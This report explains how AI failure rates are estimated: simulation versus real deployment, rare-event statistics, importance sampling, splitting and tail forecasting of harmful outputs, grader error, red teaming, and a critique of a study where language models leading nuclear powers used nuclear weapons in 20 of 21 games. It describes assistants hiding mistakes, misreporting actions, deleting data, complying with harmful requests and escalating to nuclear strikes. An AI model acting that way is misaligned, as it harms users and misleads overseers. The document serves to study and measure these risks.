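Every light eventually changed as commanded. In 42 trials, however, the camera showed a light still in the wrong state a fraction of a second after the command, and the software often reported that it had already changed. The simulator had no such delay. A half-second delay hardly matters for a lamp, but an agent that checks a heater too early may act on false information.

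The 17.5% failure rate (42 in 240) depends on how many trials used very short delays, and nearly all of the evidence comes from one home, so it is not a general failure rate for smart lights. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test in an office and a second home and found no failures in the reported or settled state. The lamps there reported a change only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras at those sites weren't fast enough to judge the shortest delays.

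A second simulator did not help catch the first one's errors. On 160 of the physical trials, the two simulators agreed whenever both could produce a verdict. But both passed 120 trials at short delays in which the camera had recorded 21 failures, so they agreed even when they were wrong. Shared errors could also explain the close match between the WildChat and Petri rankings.

Past measurements were more useful. Zhan and colleagues calculated failure rates from earlier trials, grouped by type of check and direction of the command, and fixed them before testing a new set-up. In all 11 test sessions, these rates predicted failures better than ungrouped rates did. The last eight sessions were held under controlled lighting, and in seven of them a record of how long each device had previously taken predicted failures even better. OpenAI's forecasts were similarly compared with the previous model's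 rates.

A simulated mail tool may confirm every message immediately, while a real server can hold a message for a minute and then bounce it. An assistant that tells a manager "it has been sent" would then be right in every simulated run but sometimes wrong in a real office.

### Who can run such checks

The main evidence that simulation can forecast the behaviour of deployed language models comes from OpenAI, which studied its own models using its own logs and graders. The results are more credible because Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly and reported corrections that made their results look worse, but nobody outside the company can recompute the real rates. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its safety report on GPT-5.5 describes replaying GPT-5.4 conversations before release.

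An outside researcher can use WildChat to make a forecast but can't check it unless the developer supplies the real rates or lets someone in to measure them. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) some access to its models, data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments focus on training and on use inside the company, so they may not check forecasts about public use.

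Other comparisons don't need a developer's help. University researchers ran the τ-bench study with 451 people, and Zhan and colleagues needed lights, sensors and a camera. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper routine for benchmark builders, who would use simulated customers to compare many agents, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area, and report whether the ranking holds. A company that uses the office assistant could similarly replay last month's tasks from its own records with the new version and count the hidden mistakes, then have someone check a random sample of the new version's real work a month later.

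## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary runs

Replaying a month of office tasks will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, such as the assistant wiping a client's whole mailbox. Williams and colleagues use a failure of this frequency to illustrate the limits of deployment simulation. In n representative conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is

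1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ

If an assistant wipes a user's mailbox in one of every 10 million conversations, a test of one million simulated conversations has about a 10% chance of showing the failure at least once. By the rule of three, a 95% chance takes about 30 million conversations, which would cost $60 million at $2 each. The failure still matters, because an assistant that handles a billion conversations would wipe about 100 mailboxes.

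Measuring the rate takes many more runs than seeing the failure once. A count of k rare, independent events has a standard error of about √k, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, or nearly a billion conversations. With far fewer runs, the count is almost always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

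A failure that nobody is looking for is even harder to notice. Williams and colleagues put a limit of about 0.003% on the rate of new kinds of misbehaviour. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain an expected 20 cases, the number needed to be 95% sure that none of up to ten new kinds escaped their audit. By the same standard, finding a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would take 200 million conversations.

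### Test miles and clean records

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars, with miles in place of runs. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives the study's benchmark rates for human drivers. The last two columns of the table below apply the formulas above to those rates.

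| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no higher, with 95% confidence | Miles to estimate the same rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra (2016) explains in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover the required miles without a death, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. No known fleet had even 100 cars at the time, and the faster test would have put thousands of unproven cars on public roads. An AI developer can run many simulations at once without endangering anyone, but unlike the road tests, they don't take place in real conditions.

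Even a long clean record promises little about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt). If every rate seemed equally plausible at the start, averaging over the rates that fit the clean record gives

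P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, a program would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. After a million conversations without a failure, the office assistant has an even chance of getting through the next million and a 95% chance of getting through the next 53,000.

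A team could claim more by starting with a strong belief that the system is safe, but it would need evidence for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether the developer's record could provide it. If a method has produced n safe products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next product is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is only 92%, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Similarly, a repair that removes one fault can add another, so a clean record for last month's assistant is weaker evidence about this month's update than about the version tested.

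### Drawing risky cases more often

These limits apply to observers who learn about a system only by counting its failures. A team that knows roughly which situations lead to failures, and how often those situations arise, can do better with *importance sampling*. The team samples risky cases more often than they occur in practice and gives their results less weight to compensate.

Let P(x) be the real share of case x and Q(x) its share in the team's draws. If yᵢ is 1 when run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

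p̂ = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

If the team draws a case ten times as often as it really occurs, each result from it gets a weight of one tenth. The weighting cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is right on average. Stratified sampling uses the same correction, but the weights can be much more extreme for rare events.

Suppose the office assistant sometimes deletes files it should keep, mostly when a user asks it to clear out old ones. These clean-up requests make up 0.1% of real tasks. The team makes 10,000 runs, half of them on clean-up requests.

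| Kind of task | Real share | Share of draws | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up requests | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 5,000 | 50 |
| All other tasks | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 5,000 | 0 |

The estimate is (50 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998)/10,000, or 1 failure in 100,000 tasks. If that is the true rate, 10,000 ordinary draws would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure, and the team would need about 5 million draws to see 50.

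But this estimate depends on the other tasks being as safe as they look. Suppose they fail once in 20,000 runs, which makes the overall rate 6 in 100,000. In 78% of such studies, the 5,000 runs of other tasks contain no failures, and the team reports about 1 in 100,000. In the rest, at least one failure with a weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000 or more. The estimates are right on average, but nearly every one is far too low or far too high. A team can use the effective sample size to detect that a few large weights dominate its result, but not that its runs missed failures that would have had large weights.

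As with stratified draws, the method also fails if the team leaves out a kind of task or misjudges the real shares.

#### Weighting a model's own answers

When the randomness lies in a model's response to a fixed prompt, researchers with access to the model can calculate the true probability of any particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to measure how often models comply with harmful requests. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

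Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

However, each estimate applies only to the exact wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance of giving one to the worst rewording. A team that wants to know what users will experience also has to sample the different ways users word their requests.

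Long answers can make the weights very uneven because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the original model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight after 200 tokens is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to produce the rare event, but they monitor the effective sample size and restrain the training when the weights become too uneven.

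Tests of the method covered more than 300 events whose true probabilities could be established independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated attempts. That accuracy is impressive for so few samples, although training the altered model takes extra computation. But GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and the larger test model has 2.6 billion, so the results don't show that the method would work on a modern agent that writes thousands of tokens per task.

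### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Splitting* methods break a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If reaching level 3 requires passing levels 1 and 2, then

P(level 3) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2)

If an event requires three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but a team can measure each step with a modest number of runs.

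Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long response. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses. They then made small random changes to these prompts, accepting a new prompt only if its response was at least as long as the shortest of the 100 responses. They kept the top tenth of the new set and repeated the process until enough responses passed the target length.

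For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The first three steps each had a probability of 0.1 and the last had 0.335, so the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs. The same number of runs with ordinary sampling would have produced about one such response. In principle, seven steps of 1 in 10 could estimate a probability of 1 in 10 million with 6,400 runs, but Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range they could check against ordinary sampling.

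The method needs a measure that rises as the failure gets closer. Response length works well, but it is hard to say when a run is a tenth of the way to wiping a mailbox. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, but for a much narrower event, in which one particular token has the highest score.

The source of the prompts matters even more. Eshra and colleagues generate strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model instead of using prompts from people, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the small model can change the estimates by up to a factor of about 100. The estimated probability that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into severe repetition was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues caution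 that these figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Another approach is to measure the riskiest queries in a small test and predict how much riskier the worst ones will be in a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query once. The largest of these probabilities is likely to be higher when users send more queries, and Jones and colleagues found that it often grows in a regular way.

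Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in rarity has reduced the magnitude of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the magnitude will be about 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%.

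To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to rarer queries, which they justify with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This theory shows that the upper ends of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. Using a straight line assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

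In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each query would elicit a specific sentence of harmful instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

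The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting the result for 90,000 queries from 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten were off by at least a factor of 3,000 on average. The straight-line fit still did better than a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

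The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. People who want to misuse a model may change their questions once they see what works, and new products attract new kinds of request. The forecasts also assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual query can tilt it. The largest deployments in the experiments had hundreds of thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions.

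Angell and colleagues came closest to a test on newer models, using five openly available ones, including Olmo-3-7B. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a "deployment" set (70%), then used the test set to predict the worst-case risk in the deployment set. The predictions were accurate, which supports using measured probabilities to predict risk on similar queries. But the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set and contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the result provides little evidence about extrapolating to a deployment thousands of times larger than the test.

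### Grader errors at low rates

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure, and a grader that works well for common behaviour can be useless for rare behaviour. Suppose the assistant hides a mistake in 0.1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake hidden | 100 | 90 |
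| No mistake hidden | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The grader reports a rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in 12 is correct. If an update eliminated the behaviour, the reported rate would fall only to 1.0%.

If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result. With a reported rate r, a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the true rate is

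p = (r − f)/(s − f)

Here the formula gives a true rate of (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.9%, the true rate would be 0.21%, and at 1.1% the formula would give an impossible negative rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 correctly labelled runs without the behaviour.

It is usually easier to have people read all 1,089 flagged transcripts, which would leave 90 genuine cases and an estimate of 0.09%. Even this would be impractical for the mailbox failure, because the grader would raise about 300,000 false alarms among 30 million conversations, with only about three genuine failures to find.

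Importance sampling can make false alarms more damaging. In the file-deletion example, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false failures, each with a weight of 1.998, among the 5,000 other tasks, raising the estimated rate from 0.001% to about 1%. People should therefore check the failures with the largest weights first.

Repeated sampling also gives a judge more chances to be wrong. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when they took its most probable answer, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge's error rate was probably lower, because it flagged an answer to only 17.9% of requests with Olmo-3-7B. Errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74.0%, but they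 could still matter for requests with only one or two flagged answers.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Developers often search deliberately for rare failures, a practice known as *red teaming*. A tester, or another language model, keeps changing a prompt until the assistant misbehaves. If someone finds a prompt that makes the assistant wipe a mailbox and confirms the result, the developer can start fixing the failure without knowing how often it happens.

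The search doesn't measure how often the failure occurs, because the tester chose the prompts to cause it. Users might send similar prompts every day or never. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can miss behaviour if the tester looks in the wrong place. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, whereas a set of random runs with no failures does.

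Importance sampling and splitting also concentrate on dangerous cases, but they account for how likely those cases were to begin with. They can therefore estimate a rate for the distribution of prompts or answers that the researchers specified.

A forecast can also help a team plan a search. Jones and colleagues compared a cheaper model that could write many attacks with a more expensive one that wrote fewer but better attacks. Their forecasts picked the model that would find the more dangerous query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

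A search for failures can help a team decide what to measure. Suppose testers find that the assistant wipes the wrong folder when two folders have the same name. The team can check its logs for how often two folders share a name, run extra tasks of this kind, and weight the results by that frequency. It should also keep running some ordinary tasks, because the testers may have found only one of several causes.

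## A study worked through: 21 simulated nuclear crises

There has never been a nuclear war between states, so nobody can check a simulated nuclear crisis against records of one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a preprint released in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. His results made headlines, and they show how replication counts, scenario choice and simulation rules combine.

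The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. One country, State Alpha, has the stronger nuclear forces, and the other, State Beta, has the larger army. Seven scenarios supply the reason for the crisis, such as a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals or an expected first strike. Seven scenarios and six match-ups make 42 combinations, so at least half were never played.

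On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 possible actions run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gives each a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models don't see. Any action valued at 125 or more carries a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which raises the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident is told that it was unintended.

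### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets rather than cities, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exact 95% confidence interval is 76% to 99.9%. Even the lower end is high, so the small number of games is not a good reason to doubt that nuclear use is common in this simulation.

The interval applies to further games between the same versions of these models, with the same rules and the same mix of match-ups and scenarios. The mix matters because the only exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A tournament with more games of this kind might well have produced a lower percentage.

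For a claim about nuclear crises in general, the sample size is the number of scenarios. All seven led to nuclear use in at least one game. If they were a random sample of possible crises, the 95% interval for the share of crises that can lead to nuclear use would be 59% to 100%. But Payne wrote them to put the players under pressure, so it is unclear what population even this wider interval describes.

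Payne's count of nuclear use may also include threats and accidents. He labels nuclear use "450+", after the value of a limited nuclear strike, but two actions with higher values (850 and 950) are only threats to destroy cities. If the count includes every action from 450 upwards, a game can be counted because of a threat alone. An accident can also turn a nuclear threat (350) into a strike (450). Payne separates accidents from choices in the three cases of all-out nuclear war, two of which were accidents, but not in the 20 games.

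Some summaries of the study apply its percentages to different events than the paper does. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure for nuclear threats. In the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. The paper gives 25% for all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions of 450 or more, it gives 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

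### Why 329 turns are not 329 observations

Each turn starts with the territory and forces left by earlier turns. The models see what their opponent announced and did over the last five turns, and they remember major betrayals for longer. A single early strike can therefore affect every later decision in a game, so turns from the same game form a cluster.

Long games also count for more in any average over turns. The two 40-turn games, both involving GPT-5.2, supply 80 of the 329 turns, or 24%. Payne found that opponents de-escalated after only 27% of 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats, so the figure mostly describes how opponents responded to one model.

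The unit of analysis matters most for events that never happened. In about 650 choices, the models never chose one of the eight concessions on the list. If the choices were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.5% per choice. If each game counts as one observation, zero in 21 is compatible with a concession in up to 13% of games. The result is still striking, but another 21 games could easily include a concession.

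Some of Payne's conclusions rest on even less evidence. He argues that when both sides find each other credible, a conflict can accelerate instead of stabilising. His main example is Claude's one game against itself, which lasted seven turns. GPT-5.2 had a similarly high credibility rating, but its game against itself lasted 40 turns. The two games also used different scenarios, so comparing them can't separate the effects of credibility, model and scenario.

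### The reversal under deadlines

Payne's most interesting result concerns time pressure. In nine games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Match-up | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
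|---|---|---|
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | Claude won 3 of 3 | Claude won 0 of 3 |
| Claude against Gemini | Claude won 3 of 3 | Claude won 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 against Gemini | GPT-5.2 won 0 of 1 | GPT-5.2 won 3 of 5 |

The first row looks like a complete reversal. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split this uneven. Claude won three of the six games, and if deadlines made no difference, all 20 possible sets of three wins would be equally likely. One set has all the wins in open-ended games and another has them all in deadline games, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With three games of each kind, no result could have reached the usual 5% threshold. With four of each, a complete reversal would have given p = 0.03.

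The paper's percentages are based on similarly small counts. Between open-ended and deadline games, GPT-5.2's win rate rises from 0% (0 of 4) to 75% (6 of 8), and Claude's falls from 100% (6 of 6) to 33% (2 of 6). Each change has a p-value of about 0.06, and the two are not independent because the six games between these models count towards both. GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also changed. It played Claude, the strongest player overall, in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games.

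There is better evidence that GPT-5.2 played differently in deadline games. Against other models, it took an action of 450 or more in one of four open-ended games and in all eight deadline games, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Payne reports that its median highest action rose from 175 to 900.

That still doesn't show that the deadline caused it, because deadline and scenario varied together. The alliance scenario and two scenarios about rising and declining powers had no deadline, while the other four did. Three of those four also push towards nuclear weapons in other ways. The first-strike prompt says success requires decisive nuclear action. The regime-survival prompt says all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. In the standoff scenario, one side learns that its conventional forces are weaker and that it must rely on nuclear deterrence.

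Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he can't fully isolate the effect of time, but he still thinks deadlines are the likelier explanation because each model's behaviour was consistent across scenarios. The mineral race gives him some support, because its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there. On the last turn of one, it wrote that there was no future turn in which to recover, then launched a nuclear strike.

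He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though it was told in the prompt that survival required striking first. These rounds are close to the comparison needed, but the paper gives no counts for them. A proper test would run each scenario with and without a deadline.

### What the rules contribute

Six of the 30 actions have a value of 450 or more. If two players chose actions at random, the chance of at least one picking any of these six would be 1 − 0.8² = 36% on each turn and 96% over seven turns. A high percentage of games with nuclear use therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is unusually likely to use nuclear weapons.

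The models chose these actions much less often than random players would. An appendix lists 28 such choices before the final turn of a game, out of roughly 600, or less than 5%. But a 16-turn game contains 32 choices, so if each independently had a 4.5% chance of being nuclear, 77% of games that long would include at least one nuclear choice.

The scoring also rewards escalation. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the higher action, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. A threat to destroy cities has limited effect on territory until one side has taken an action of 450 or more, so a tactical strike makes later threats more effective. If both sides choose all-out nuclear war, the game ends in mutual destruction, but a side that launches alone can win. The victory conditions do not penalise civilian deaths.

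Under these rules, the more restrained side tends to lose ground. GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games show that it was restrained, but they are weak evidence of whether restraint fails in real crises. Payne sees Claude's victories as support for Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's argument that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage. The scoring formula builds this advantage into the game, so the victories are not independent evidence for Kahn's theory.

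The prompts may also help explain the absence of concessions. In the alliance scenario, the players read that backing down will look weak and set off a wave of defections. In other scenarios, the loser faces terminal decline, foreign rule or destruction. A game that rewarded a negotiated settlement would be a fairer test of whether these models can make concessions.

More games would answer some of the open questions, but others need a different design:

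| Question | Would more games of the same kind settle it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does nuclear use occur in this simulation? | Yes | A separate count of strikes, threats and accidents |
| Does GPT-5.2 do better against Claude in the deadline scenarios? | Yes | – |
| Is the deadline the cause? | No | The same scenarios with and without one |
| Do the menu and scoring encourage nuclear use? | No | The same scenarios under other rules |
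| Would newer models behave the same way? | No | Games with those models |
| Would an AI adviser make a real crisis more dangerous? | No | Studies of how officials use its advice |

Testing whether a deadline changes GPT-5.2's chance of beating Claude wouldn't take many games. If its true chance were 25% without a deadline and 75% with one, about 12 games of each kind would give roughly 80% power to detect the difference.

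### Payne's case and his critics

Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and as a small sample of possible crises. He says 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give robust statistical confidence in every finding, and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested.

He gives three reasons for doing the work anyway. Models can play thousands of games about events for which there are no data, which would be useful if researchers first established where the models reason like people. The games can also suggest new ideas about deterrence and bargaining. Finally, armed forces already use AI to support decisions. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he expects such systems to shape the advice human strategists receive. So it is useful to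 know that a model can be restrained in one crisis and launch a nuclear strike in another, even if nobody knows how often it would do so outside the game.

The nuclear policy researcher Ankit Panda and the war-gaming specialist Andrew Reddie call Payne's work thoughtful but object to treating such games as evidence about human conflict. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that war games are meant to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models provides data only on language models. Payne hopes to use models to explore human crises, but that depends on a comparison with people that his study doesn't include.

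Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalated because they learned a one-sided picture of nuclear strategy from public texts. Much of the published writing is about threats and resolve, and less is about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie's explanation is plausible, but they don't test it, and they acknowledge that nobody can be sure how much each of these influences affects a model.

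Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the structure of the game instead. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they set their own goals and avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. In the third, Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

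The third version shows that models can escalate to nuclear use without a menu that lists it. The contrast with the second suggests that the objective mattered, but League and Dawson made "just a few runs" of each version. If they made three of each, even a perfect split between the two versions would give p = 0.10, as in the games between Claude and GPT-5.2. They say their results can't distinguish the effect of the game from the disposition of the model, and they can't explain why their first two versions differed from Payne's games, which had both fixed goals and a menu.

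Their proposed experiment would separate these factors. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, with four conditions that pair either menu or free-form moves with either assigned or self-chosen goals. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs. With 300, each comparison would be between two groups of 150 runs, enough for 80% power to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points. They propose testing other models later.

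Other war-game studies already vary one feature at a time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares models' choices in the tenth round of a game when only the language of the prompt differs, so earlier choices can't cause the difference. This avoids the dependence between turns in Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies its scenarios by adding sentences that describe an existential threat or mention particular nuclear options. A similar design could separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a threat of annihilation.

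*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland. Prompts that primed the players for coercion increased escalation in all eight models tested, with a reported p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A value that small requires a very large number of observations, and rounds within a game are not independent. If each model counts as one observation, eight changes in the same direction give p = 0.008, which is still good evidence of an effect in this game.

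*Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave language models and human experts the same war game, which had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. Running Payne's scenarios with experienced officials would show whether people also escalate under his rules. If they did, the rules would be a likelier cause than anything peculiar to language models, although officials might also escalate because they know that nobody will die in a game.
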